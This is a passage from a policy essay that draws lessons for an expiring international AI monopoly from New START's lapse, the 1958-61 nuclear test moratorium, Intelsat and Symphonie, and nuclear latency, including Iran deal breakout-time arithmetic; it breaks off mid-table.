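In September 2025, Putin offered to keep observing New START's main limits, without inspections, for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. Donald Trump called it "a good idea" in October. In January he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires", and promised a better agreement, according to remarks collected by the nuclear security organisation NTI. Negotiators discussed a last-minute arrangement, but the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026 without one, and the United States later rejected Putin's offer.

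The American case for letting the limits expire was that Russia no longer allowed verification and that the treaty left out China. In Geneva the next day, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported. Mark Schneider's *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (2026) also defended the decision. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators on New START, saw a more immediate danger. She told a Senate committee that if Washington ignored the offer, Russia could quickly get ahead in loading extra warheads onto its missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

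There has been no public sign of that sprint. In May 2026, Kristensen and colleagues wrote that Russia appeared to be below the old limits and had indicated it would stay there for now. Putin had said he would reconsider in 2027. Both countries are still replacing old missiles and bombers under programmes they planned while the treaty was in force, and those programmes are running late. Russia successfully tested its long-delayed Sarmat missile in May. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute expects both countries to deploy more warheads in the years ahead (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). It also estimates that China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. American advocates of a larger force cite China's growing arsenal as their main reason.

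Diplomacy has produced little. In an interview with Russian state media, Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the treaty's end on American readiness to use its reserve capacity (Sputnik, *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear*, 2026). The accusation is self-serving, since Russia has its own reserve and had already suspended the treaty. But it shows how one side can present the other's legal hedge as proof of bad intentions. In September, the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

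On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Daryl Kimball notes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that there are still no negotiations on limits, and wants the nuclear powers to freeze their forces and pledge not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. Ten months after New START expired, support for keeping its limits is weakening even in Russia, which had offered to keep them. On 5 December, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, doubted that returning to the old agreements would be useful. He said Russia now had to take account of French plans for nuclear deterrence in Europe and of the British and French arsenals, according to Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026).

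### Why only one expiry led to a building race

After 1936, the navies started building at once, but the new ships took years to finish. King George V took about four years and Yamato slightly longer. A country that fell behind in January 1937 therefore had time to notice and respond. But it could not catch up quickly if it started late, so governments were unwilling to wait and see.

Stored warheads present almost the reverse situation. Either side could add hundreds within weeks, but its rival could do the same soon after. Each already has enough warheads to destroy the other, so a short lead would be worth little. In the earlier payoff terms, a country gains little more by breaking out alone than by complying, and waiting while a rival breaks out leaves it only slightly worse off than racing would. That may be why neither country has rushed to add warheads. Ten months is also a short time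 to judge by, since reloading land-based missiles could take years and both countries have limited budgets.

An AI project's members could resemble either group. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned at gigawatt scale would take twelve. A member that had to build a data centre would be closer to a navy in 1937, though with a much shorter wait. A member that already had the chips, and took the project's model weights home, would be closer to a nuclear power with warheads in storage. The warhead comparison is reassuring only if the member's rivals have similar reserves and a few months' lead in AI does not matter much. If AI can speed up its own development, such a lead might matter a great deal.

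The preparations also differed in how easily others could see them. Foreign governments could read the Vinson-Trammell Act and count ships under construction, but they could not see Japan's ship drawings, and Japan later hid the ships behind screens. Governments can count missile silos and submarines by satellite, but telling how many warheads a missile carries is much harder without opening it, so inspections mattered. A large data centre is easier to find than a set of drawings, but outsiders cannot see what its chips are doing.

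Governments could write limits on preparation into an AI agreement, and New START offers a partial model. Its negotiators capped unused launchers to stop either side from expanding quickly, but did not limit stored warheads. An AI agreement that restricted only training runs would similarly leave chip stocks unlimited. To prevent this, it would have to limit how many advanced chips each member could own, including those used for ordinary commercial services. Finke warns that extending the limits to cover preparation would make the agreement harder to enforce.

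## Secret preparation under a moratorium: nuclear testing, 1958 to 1961

The naval limits and New START ended on dates that every member knew in advance, but the halt in nuclear testing that began in late 1958 had an end date for only its first fourteen months. After that, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union continued to hold off testing without a treaty, inspectors or an agreed end date. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 after preparing in secret, and the United States needed almost eight months to restart its own atmospheric tests.

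### A halt without a treaty

By 1958, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests had become a political problem around the world. The Soviet Union announced in March that it would stop testing, and in August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that all three countries carried out last-minute tests in the weeks before the talks.

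Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to the date for the talks but not to a moratorium, according to the foreword of Ogle (1985), *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*. Ogle was a Los Alamos physicist who helped to run the American tests. The Soviet Union tested until 3 November. Four days later, Eisenhower complained publicly in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958). The Soviet tests then stopped too.

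The American pledge not to test expired on 31 December 1959. Secretary of State Christian Herter wanted to continue the moratorium week by week without committing to any period, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any resumption first. He added that laboratory research on weapons would continue. From then on, each government had to guess how long the others would refrain from testing.

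The Geneva talks stalled over verification. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The two sides came close to a partial ban in spring 1960, but then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. In 1961, the Americans and British lowered their demand from 20 annual inspections in each country to 12, while the Soviet Union would accept only three. It also wanted a Soviet, a Western and a neutral official to run the control system jointly, which would have given it a veto.

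Pressure to test grew on both sides. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had favoured resuming tests since February 1961, and a Gallup poll that July found more than two-to-one support for doing so even if the Soviet Union did not.

### The Soviet resumption

On 10 July 1961, Khrushchev summoned his weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them that testing would resume that autumn (Wellerstein 2021, *An unearthly spectacle*). The physicist Andrei Sakharov argued that more tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev angrily told him to keep out of politics. Yet at the end of the month, Khrushchev told John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that he was under strong pressure to test and had so far put off the decision. He said he had cheered up his scientists by predicting that the Americans would resume testing, which would free the scientists to try out their own bomb.

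Moscow announced on 30 August that it would resume testing, and the first explosion followed 49 hours later, Time reported. The foreword to Ogle's book counts 45 tests in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton (the force of a million tons of TNT). Later lists give 57 Soviet tests for all of 1961. On 30 October, a bomber dropped the largest bomb ever exploded, over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Wellerstein puts its yield at 50 megatons, about a tenth of the total from all nuclear tests in history. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) gives 58 megatons.

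The order to resume testing came at the July meeting, but the wider preparations are harder to date. The team built the giant bomb in about four months, partly by reusing the casing of a bomb that the Soviet Union had abandoned in the 1950s and a more efficient design that they had first tested in February 1958. Some of them had sketched a very large bomb in 1960, after reading speculation in the foreign press. Preparing dozens of other tests in the seven weeks after the meeting would have been difficult, which supports Kennedy's later statement that secret preparations had gone on "for many months". American intelligence agencies also noticed in hindsight that Soviet interest in a treaty had faded from early spring. They reported this on 7 September, six days after the first explosion, in *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), which the State Department later published.

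Before the resumption, American officials had mostly argued about whether the Soviet Union was testing in secret. That summer, Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built and tested American weapons, said there was no convincing evidence of it. The monitoring network under discussion in Geneva was meant to detect explosions. It would not have shown whether the Soviet Union was preparing to test, because a country can design bombs, build them and move them to a test site without setting one off.

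Preparing to test was also legal, because no treaty banned testing. Eisenhower had declared the United States free to test, though Khrushchev had vowed for months not to resume first. The Soviet statement of 30 August accused the United States of being about to start underground tests. The accusation was self-serving but had some basis, since the AEC had been planning a short underground series since June and reporters had toured its new tunnels in Nevada in July.

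### How American readiness decayed

The United States had held its largest tests in the Pacific, and its readiness declined fastest there. Officials made cuts there because they needed to save money and expected public fear of fallout to lead at least to a ban on open-air tests. During 1959, the army cut its presence at the Eniwetok test site from 1,000 people to 20 and handed its duties to a contractor. That August, the government disbanded the scientific group that had run overseas tests for more than ten years, which Ogle thought was possibly the most serious single step in the decline. The task force above that group closed on 30 June 1961, ten days before Khrushchev's meeting with his scientists.

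Other projects in Nevada kept people working and equipment in use, and most of the experienced staff stayed. The AEC dug tunnels for research on detecting underground explosions, and its laboratories worked on nuclear rockets and on using nuclear explosions for excavation.

Even so, fear of publicity held back preparations in Nevada. General Betts, who directed military applications at the AEC, had instructions to do nothing that the press could pick up, and he saw no way to secretly drill the deep holes that one laboratory wanted. At the end of August, nobody had authorised the drilling, and the purchase of extra cable for the measuring instruments was still only planned. Betts estimated that the country was ready for perhaps four tests that would yield useful measurements.

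The first American underground test came on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. Betts had told the laboratories that keeping to the schedule mattered more than taking measurements. The large atmospheric series did not begin until late April 1962. It used Christmas Island, a British possession, instead of Eniwetok.

Four colleagues who completed Ogle's book after his death attribute the contrast to the other projects in Nevada, which had protected staff and equipment, while the Pacific had no comparable projects to protect them. The colleagues supported continued testing and wanted the episode to serve as a warning, but the dates fit their explanation.

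Lost readiness explains only part of the eight-month delay. In early September 1961, the AEC's general manager estimated that the agency could test in the open air over Nevada within a few weeks, and overseas in three months at the earliest. Kennedy hesitated to do either. On 3 September, he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered Khrushchev a ban on tests that produced fallout, with no new inspections, but the Soviet Union tested again on the next two days. In November Kennedy ordered preparations for open-air tests, but he didn't approve the series until March 1962. Ogle doubted that keeping Eniwetok in working order would have made the tests happen any sooner.

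During the moratorium, the laboratories also approved some weapons for the stockpile without testing them, because they trusted their calculations. Robert Thorn, deputy director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1985 that when the laboratories finally tested those weapons, some worked and others did not. Thorn was arguing against a complete test ban, so he had a reason to stress the failures.

### What the surprise gained

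In an address that the White House released as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy said that the tests had not given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, but that its laboratories now had data to work on for two or three years. The tests had also brought the Soviet total at a megaton or more to 30, compared with 20 by the United States before the moratorium. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported that a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had found the Soviet Union catching up in many areas. According to the intelligence estimate of September 1961, new designs were very unlikely to become working weapons within a few months. The giant bomb was too heavy for Soviet missiles.

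A country that prepares in secret can start testing as soon as it announces that it will, so its lead lasts roughly as long as its rival takes to restart. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the United States took two weeks to resume underground tests and almost eight months to resume tests in the open air. If every government expects its rivals to need months, resuming first becomes more attractive, and each has more reason to fear that another will do it. A moratorium therefore becomes more fragile as its members become less ready to test, particularly if one member loses readiness faster than the others.

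The members of an exclusive AI project would probably lose readiness at different rates too. Engineers in a country with a large commercial AI industry would stay in practice by working on models below the threshold, much as other projects kept the Nevada teams together. A country that had left AI development to the project might have to assemble a team from scratch. The first country could restart faster even if it had hidden nothing and spent nothing on a national programme.

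### Readiness as a condition of the 1963 ban

In the same address, Kennedy said the United States had studied observing another moratorium while staying constantly ready to test, and had "found it impossible of execution". He said leading scientists would not keep working on an experiment that might never take place, and large laboratories could not stand by indefinitely in case another country broke an agreement. He ruled out any further moratorium without inspections. Time reported that he wanted inspectors to look for preparations as well as tests.

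The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments signed in August 1963, met neither wish. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where the dispute over inspections had been hardest to settle. It had no end date, though a member could withdraw with three months' notice.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff would accept the treaty only with safeguards. One was that the country maintain "the readiness and the determination to resume atmospheric testing promptly", according to the State Department's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The administration promised this to the Senate as Safeguard C, and also promised a vigorous programme of underground tests and strong weapons laboratories. Opposition from the Joint Chiefs would have doomed the treaty in the Senate, in Burr and Montford's judgement, so the promises helped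 to bring the ban into force.

At first, the government took Safeguard C seriously. The air force kept bombers and specially equipped aircraft for renewed testing, and laboratory staff joined realistic exercises. In September 1964, the New Zealand Press Association's *Nuclear Tests* reported plans for a rehearsal near Johnston Island in the Pacific that would include everything except nuclear explosives. The aim was to be able to resume testing within two or three months if the Soviet Union broke the treaty.

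That would have greatly reduced the advantage of surprise. A government that withdrew legally would have had to give three months' notice, and the United States could have been ready by then too. A government that broke the treaty without warning could have hoped for a lead of two or three months, compared with almost eight in 1961.

Kennedy's doubts about keeping a test programme on standby proved right within several years. In 1969, the AEC and the Defense Department cut the programme's budget and accepted a slower response. The programme had effectively ended by 1975, when the air force withdrew its support and President Ford removed the word "promptly" from the commitment. Even Senator Henry Jackson, a strong supporter of the safeguards, had turned to more pressing matters. Ogle's colleagues wrote in 1985 that the military no longer had the expertise to run such tests. The underground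 programme and the laboratories fared better because they had real work to do.

In 1978, the Carter administration drew on this experience while negotiating a complete test ban. It decided that any ban must be temporary and allow small nuclear experiments in Nevada, partly to keep the United States ready to resume full-scale tests when the ban expired. The negotiators never finished the treaty, but its members would have been preparing for its end from the first day, as its terms allowed.

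Open American preparations to resume testing probably helped stabilize the 1963 test ban in its early years. They won over the treaty's most powerful domestic critics and reduced the lead a country could expect to gain by cheating. They also lacked the secrecy that had made the Soviet preparations of 1961 so damaging to trust, and the Soviet Union kept to the treaty even though the United States was preparing for its failure.

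But the ban did not depend on readiness for long, since neither country returned to open-air tests after the American capability lapsed. The ban more likely lasted because underground testing was still allowed. Both countries could go on developing weapons without breaking the treaty, so they had much less to gain by leaving it. This also meant that the arms race continued, as Burr and Montford point out. An AI monopoly that let its members train fairly powerful models of their own might be stable for the same reason, but it would also keep every member close to having a frontier programme.

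## Intelsat: members that built their own satellites inside a monopoly

The arms treaties and the test moratorium limited what rivals could do separately. The closest precedent for an exclusive AI project is a joint venture, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat. Governments founded it in 1964 to run a single worldwide system of communications satellites, on temporary terms that they had to renegotiate from 1969. Several governments began building their own satellites while they were members.

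### The bargain of 1964

In 1962, the US Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up the system with foreign partners. The United States was far ahead in the technology. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) reports that European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the means. They settled for the best terms they could get.

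Comsat, the American member, managed the system and started with about 61% of the votes. Countries that joined later could never hold more than 17% together, which kept the American share above half. Major decisions needed 12.5 percentage points beyond Comsat's share, so the Americans had to win some European support. But on some urgent matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, 8.5 points were enough after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them.

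The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) set a timetable for replacing these terms. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. The members aimed to have the new terms in force by 1 January 1970. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so a later negotiation would favour Europe. American negotiators accepted this in exchange for early control, and tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

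The timetable set a deadline for starting talks but no end date for the interim agreement. That agreement stayed in force until a permanent one replaced it in February 1973, three years late, and the United States kept its majority until then. Keeping the old terms in force by default protects members from a sudden end to the agreement, but it also gives any member that prefers those terms a reason to negotiate slowly.

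Intelsat's exclusive right was informal. The Europeans wanted any member to be free to set up a separate system if its national interest required one, but the Americans refused. According to *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* (Schwartz, 1986), the negotiators got around the dispute by putting the phrase "single global commercial communications satellite system" in the preamble, agreeing to reopen the question after five years, and promising each other orally that members would use only Intelsat's satellites in the meantime.

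### Symphonie and the American rockets

European members wanted work for their own industries. When bids were equal in quality, price and delivery, Intelsat was supposed to spread contracts among its members roughly in proportion to their shares. But American companies had a long head start. Firms outside the United States got none of the work on the first generation of satellites, 3% on the second and 6% on the third, according to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970). Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts royalty-free, but only for Intelsat's own system, and the arrangement excluded anything to do with rockets.

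In June 1967, France and West Germany merged their national programmes to build two communications satellites called Symphonie. They planned to launch the first in late 1969, just before Intelsat's permanent terms were due. The CIA concluded that they wanted to catch up with American aerospace technology, win more Intelsat contracts and avoid a minor role in the organisation. The two governments called the project experimental, but French officials privately described it as the first stage of a working system. By 1969, France was asking how Washington would react if Symphonie carried telephone calls and television to Africa.

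Symphonie needed a rocket, which gave the United States leverage. In November 1968, three months before the conference on permanent terms, the White House telecommunications adviser James O'Connell wrote in the memorandum *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968* (1968) that launches were "the one area where the United States can protect its commitments to INTELSAT". He opposed promising anyone, including Canada, a launch before the conference without safeguards for Intelsat. Canada wanted a satellite for domestic use, and if it got a launch, O'Connell expected France to demand one for Symphonie and, if refused, to complain that the Americans and Canadians had rigged the rules.

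NASA had offered in October to launch Symphonie for a fee if both sides agreed that it was experimental. A French diplomat welcomed the offer but regretted that the American definition of an experiment seemed to exclude even regular government messages. Symphonie's managers concluded that the United States would not launch an operational European system, and chose Europa II, a European rocket still in development.

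That choice was expensive. Europa II could carry only 400 pounds to the required orbit, so the engineers had to cut the transmitting antennas from three to two. By 1970, the programme's expected cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million. Europa II failed in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in 1973. France and West Germany then went back to NASA, which launched the satellites from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975. NASA's contract allowed experimental and humanitarian uses but not commercial ones, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*.

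The condition kept Symphonie from competing with Intelsat, but it also strengthened the case for Ariane, a new rocket that European governments approved in July 1973. André Lebeau, a former president of the French space agency, later argued that Europe would never have approved Ariane if the United States had sold the two Symphonie launches without special conditions. He probably overstated the American role, since France and Belgium had wanted a European rocket all along, and West Germany and Britain agreed to Ariane as part of a bargain that also funded projects they cared about more. By the 1990s, Ariane had most of the world's commercial launch market, and countries that wanted their own satellites no longer depended on American rockets.

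### The rule on economic harm

By the time the conference opened in February 1969, Intelsat had grown from 14 members to 68. The United States wanted every member to promise not to set up or use other satellites for international public communications. A group led by France wanted to allow regional systems. The Americans had weakened their case by proposing domestic satellites outside Intelsat, and Schwartz notes that the Europeans then pressed their demands harder.

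By the end of 1970, Intelsat's members had accepted regional systems in principle. The CIA attributed this to pressure from Symphonie's backers, along with other West European countries and Japan. The project thus gave France and West Germany bargaining power four years before Symphonie flew. The permanent agreement also capped the American vote at 40% and ended Comsat's role as manager after a transition.

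Under Article XIV(d) of the permanent agreement, a member that wanted a separate system for international public communications had to consult Intelsat first. It had to show that its satellites would not interfere with Intelsat's signals or cause "significant economic harm" to the global system. Intelsat also checked that the new system would not hinder direct links between its members. The Assembly of Parties, in which each country had one vote, then had six months to give its findings, which were only recommendations. Domestic systems needed just a technical check, and military systems were exempt.

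Nobody defined "significant". The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) noted in a 1985 decision, reproduced by the Japanese space agency, JAXA, that the negotiators had chosen the word as a compromise between "substantial" and "any" harm. From 1977, Intelsat estimated how much its costs and charges would change if traffic moved to the proposed system. It set no limit on the acceptable change and judged each case separately. The table gives four of the results, from Schwartz and the FCC decision.

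| System | Countries involved | Cleared | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palapa-B | Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand | 1979 | Linking remote places through Intelsat would have cost too much |
| European system (Eutelsat) | 22 European countries | 1979 | Distances were short and ground lines already existed |
| Arabsat | Arab League states | 1980 | Ground lines would otherwise have carried the traffic |
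| Use of the Soviet Intersputnik system | Algeria | 1980 | Little traffic would leave Intelsat |

Intelsat reviewed six separate systems in its first decade under the permanent agreement and found no significant harm in any of them. It also cleared later expansions of the European system, including one for business data services. The reasons in the table are plausible, and these systems probably did take little traffic from Intelsat. But members may also have been reluctant to refuse another member something they might one day want themselves.

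American launch policy made the rule stricter in practice than its wording. In October 1970, the State Department told the Europeans that the United States would launch a regional satellite unless Intelsat voted against it. The Europeans took this to mean that two thirds of the members would have to vote against. Four months later, under pressure from Comsat and the American aerospace industry, the department instead required two thirds of the members to vote in favour. Until Ariane was available, a country that needed an American rocket could not safely ignore Intelsat's recommendation.

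The United States eventually abandoned the single system. In 1983 and 1984, five American companies applied to run their own satellites between the United States and Europe or Latin America. On 28 November 1984, President Reagan determined that the national interest required separate international systems. The new companies could sell or lease capacity for television and businesses' internal networks, but could not connect to the public telephone network, which provided Intelsat's main income. The government considered this restriction enough to prevent significant economic harm to Intelsat. It had already indicated in 1981 that it would not be bound by an unfavourable finding if it believed it had met its obligations in good faith. Intelsat began to privatise in July 2001 (Katkin, 2005, *Communication Breakdown?*).

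### Intelsat as a model for AI

Hadshar and MacAskill present Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance. The founders signed their agreement only two years after Congress created Comsat, and the satellites covered the globe by 1969. Hadshar and MacAskill attribute this speed partly to the small number of negotiators and partly to the interim terms, which let governments postpone their hardest disagreements. The United States got control over early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use, and in return gave up influence later. They suggest that a similar exchange might suit an AGI project, though the United States would have less reason to agree if it expected its lead in AI to grow. MacAskill's 2026 treaty draft, which Forethought says "draws heavily from Intelsat", also has an interim stage followed by a later one.

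Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge that AGI would matter more to armed forces than communications satellites did, and that private companies lead its development. The United States also depends on allies for chips and chip-making machines, whereas it could build satellites without their help. Hadshar and MacAskill leave open whether an international AGI project is a good idea, whether anyone could enforce members' commitments once one of them had a decisive advantage, and how a project could share useful technology while holding back the dangerous parts.

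Their report concentrates on Intelsat's early years, but the later history is more informative about what members do as a monopoly's terms come up for renewal. France and West Germany prepared openly and slowly. Symphonie took seven and a half years from agreement to launch, and everyone involved in Intelsat knew about it. Secrecy would have made little sense, because France and West Germany wanted other governments to take their satellites into account in the negotiations.

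The preparation was mostly harmless, because a second satellite system endangered nobody. At worst, it could take some of Intelsat's revenue or interfere with its signals, and engineers could predict and correct the interference. A country that waited while its neighbours built satellites lost little, so it had little reason to rush. But if one member of an AI project started a frontier programme, the others might fear for their security and start their own before any consultation was over. A rule like Article XIV(d) would be a weak defence against this. Members would have to agree on what counted as significant harm to safety, and reviewing programmes one at a time could miss the danger of having several at once.

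Intelsat could also lose its exclusive right and still serve its purpose, which was to connect countries. It continued to do so alongside its competitors, and had 148 members by the mid-1990s. An AI monopoly meant to prevent a race would lose much of its purpose as soon as one member started a separate programme. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving development to one or more companies with shareholders around the world, and considers this more practical than an Intelsat-style body, especially if AGI comes soon. Having several companies would avoid the expiry of an exclusive right, but it would also leave no monopoly to restrain a race.

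Of everything in this history, control of rockets most resembles current AI policy. A national AI programme would need advanced chips as much as Symphonie needed a rocket, and a few countries control the supply of those chips. American launch conditions kept Symphonie out of the market but helped to persuade Europe to build Ariane. Withholding chips could likewise encourage countries to develop their own. That could be a serious problem for a permanent monopoly. It might be acceptable for one meant to last only five or ten years, because a country starting from little would probably need at least that long to build an advanced chip industry.

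## Nuclear latency, hedging and the expiring limits of the Iran deal

A member of an exclusive AI project can prepare for the end of the monopoly by making sure it could quickly start a programme of its own. Several governments have taken this approach to nuclear weapons since the 1950s. A state has latency if it has the technology, materials and skills to build a forbidden capability quickly, and it is hedging if it deliberately maintains that latency without building the capability.

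A country can acquire nuclear latency without meaning to, because the hardest part of making a bomb is producing the material, and some civilian plants can do that. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power stations need 3% to 5% and a bomb needs about 90%, but the same machines can produce both. The other way to get bomb material is to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel in a reprocessing plant.

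The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 prohibits most countries from building nuclear weapons. It allows them to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel for peaceful purposes if they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so a state can legally get most of the way to a bomb.

### Japan, Sweden and South Korea

The political scientist Vipin Narang distinguishes three kinds of hedging in *Seeking the Bomb* (2022). A technical hedger builds up a civilian nuclear industry that would help with a bomb, but does no weapons work. An insurance hedger prepares in case an ally stops protecting it. A hard hedger works on many parts of a weapon but puts off the decision to build one, often because its politicians disagree.

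Japan is an insurance hedger. In 1969, a secret Foreign Ministry planning paper advised going without nuclear weapons for the time being while keeping the economic and technical potential to make them. Japan now owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium. Most of it is in Britain and France, but the nearly 9 tonnes in Japan would be enough for about a thousand bombs by the IAEA's rule of thumb. Officially, the plutonium is for reactor fuel, and the IAEA inspects it.

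Sweden was a hard hedger. Its military scientists were studying how to build a bomb by the late 1940s, and the governing Social Democrats were split over whether to build one. In 1958 they settled on a compromise that allowed research into protection against nuclear attack but no work on designing a weapon. The permitted research still covered much of what a designer would need to know. Politicians called the policy "freedom of action". Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and wound down the work over the next few years.

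South Korea is moving towards greater nuclear latency with American help. Under a 2015 agreement, it can enrich uranium only with American consent. In a joint statement in November 2025, the United States supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, and approved South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines. Early in 2026, South Korea set up a government team to negotiate the terms. President Lee Jae-myung has said the country does not want nuclear weapons, though about three quarters of South Koreans surveyed by the Asan Institute in 2025 said they did. Enrichment would serve the country's large nuclear power industry, but it would also shorten the path to a bomb.

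### Does latency protect a country?

In *Almost Nuclear* (2015), Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach listed 253 enrichment and reprocessing facilities from 1939 to 2012, including small laboratories. They found that 31 countries had such a facility at some point, and only ten of these went on to build nuclear weapons. They also found that countries with latency were less likely to become targets in military disputes, which range from threats of force to war.

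Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark were less optimistic in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017). They found little evidence that latency deterred other countries and some evidence that it attracted economic sanctions.

In his later book, *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann accepts part of both findings. He suggests three ways a country without a bomb might deter an attack. It could threaten to start building one in response, or to finish one during a long war and use it then. Its enemies might also doubt that it has no bomb. But he also finds that latency can set off arms races and preventive attacks. It is more likely to bring security when a country is visibly holding back from a weapons programme, and danger when others think it is heading for a bomb.

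Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) concludes that countries with an intermediate level of nuclear technology get the most from their negotiating partners, because a country with little of it cannot credibly threaten to build a bomb and one that is very close to a bomb cannot easily make a credible promise to stop.

The statistics cannot settle the disagreement. Many latent countries, such as Japan, Germany and the Netherlands, are rich and have American protection, so they might have been safe without any enrichment plant. Researchers can adjust for alliances and wealth, but with only 31 countries the results depend heavily on how they make those adjustments.

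Fuhrmann finds that latency is safer when others believe its owner will not use it, and this condition on its benefits is the most relevant finding for a monopoly with a sunset. Under a permanent ban, a government can show restraint year after year. Near a sunset, everyone expects members to use their latency, and to do so legally, so their neighbours can infer less from past restraint about what they will do next.

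### Calculating breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need, from the decision to cheat, to obtain the forbidden capability. For uranium, analysts usually count only the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb:

breakout time = enrichment work still needed ÷ enrichment work done per year

They measure the work in separative work units (SWU). Suppose that a plant turns *F* kilograms of uranium into *P* kilograms of product and *T* kilograms of waste, and that the fractions of uranium-235 in them are *x*<sub>F</sub>, *x*<sub>P</sub> and *x*<sub>T</sub>. No material disappears, so *F* = *P* + *T* and *Fx*<sub>F</sub> = *Px*<sub>P</sub> + *Tx*<sub>T</sub>. The work is

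*W* = *P*·V(*x*<sub>P</sub>) + *T*·V(*x*<sub>T</sub>) − *F*·V(*x*<sub>F</sub>), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)].

V(*x*) is zero for an even mixture of uranium-235 and other uranium, and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. The formula therefore measures how much purer the product and waste are, taken together, than the original uranium.

The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, as roughly enough for a bomb. The 2015 Iran deal allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest type. If each does about 0.9 separative work units (SWU) a year, together they do about 4,550. The table shows how long they would take to produce the 27.8 kg from three starting materials, and how long the same number of machines would take if each were five times as productive.

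| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work still needed | Time with IR-1s | Time with better machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 14 months | 12 weeks |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 840 kg | 1,460 SWU | 4 months | 3 weeks |
| Enriched to 60% | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 5 days | 1 day |

(The waste is assumed to contain 0.3%, 0.7% and 20% uranium-235 respectively.)

A stockpile shortens breakout time by reducing the work still needed, and better centrifuges shorten it by increasing the rate of work. For each kilogram of uranium-235, a plant has to process about 141 kg of natural uranium, but only 27 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67% and less than 2 kg at 60%. Because most of the excess material is removed early, uranium enriched to 3.67% has already had almost three quarters of the work done to bring it to weapons grade.

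These times are for a plant that runs perfectly. They leave out the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges and the months or longer it could take to turn the uranium into a usable weapon. Negotiators concentrate on the uranium because inspectors can watch a large enrichment plant, while a small workshop that shapes metal and tests explosives is much harder to find.

### What the 2015 deal limited, and for how long

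Iran signed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. At the time, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges and several tonnes of enriched uranium, and the Obama administration put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. American negotiators wanted to lengthen it to at least a year and keep it there for at least ten years.

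Besides limiting the centrifuges, the deal capped Iran's stockpile at 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to no more than 3.67%. That much gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, a quarter of what a bomb would need. If Iran had used all of it and made up the rest from natural uranium, it would have needed about 4,400 SWU. The permitted centrifuges, at 4,550 SWU a year, would have taken between 11 and 12 months, close to the negotiators' target.

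The restrictions were due to end in stages.

| Restriction | Scheduled end |
|---|---|
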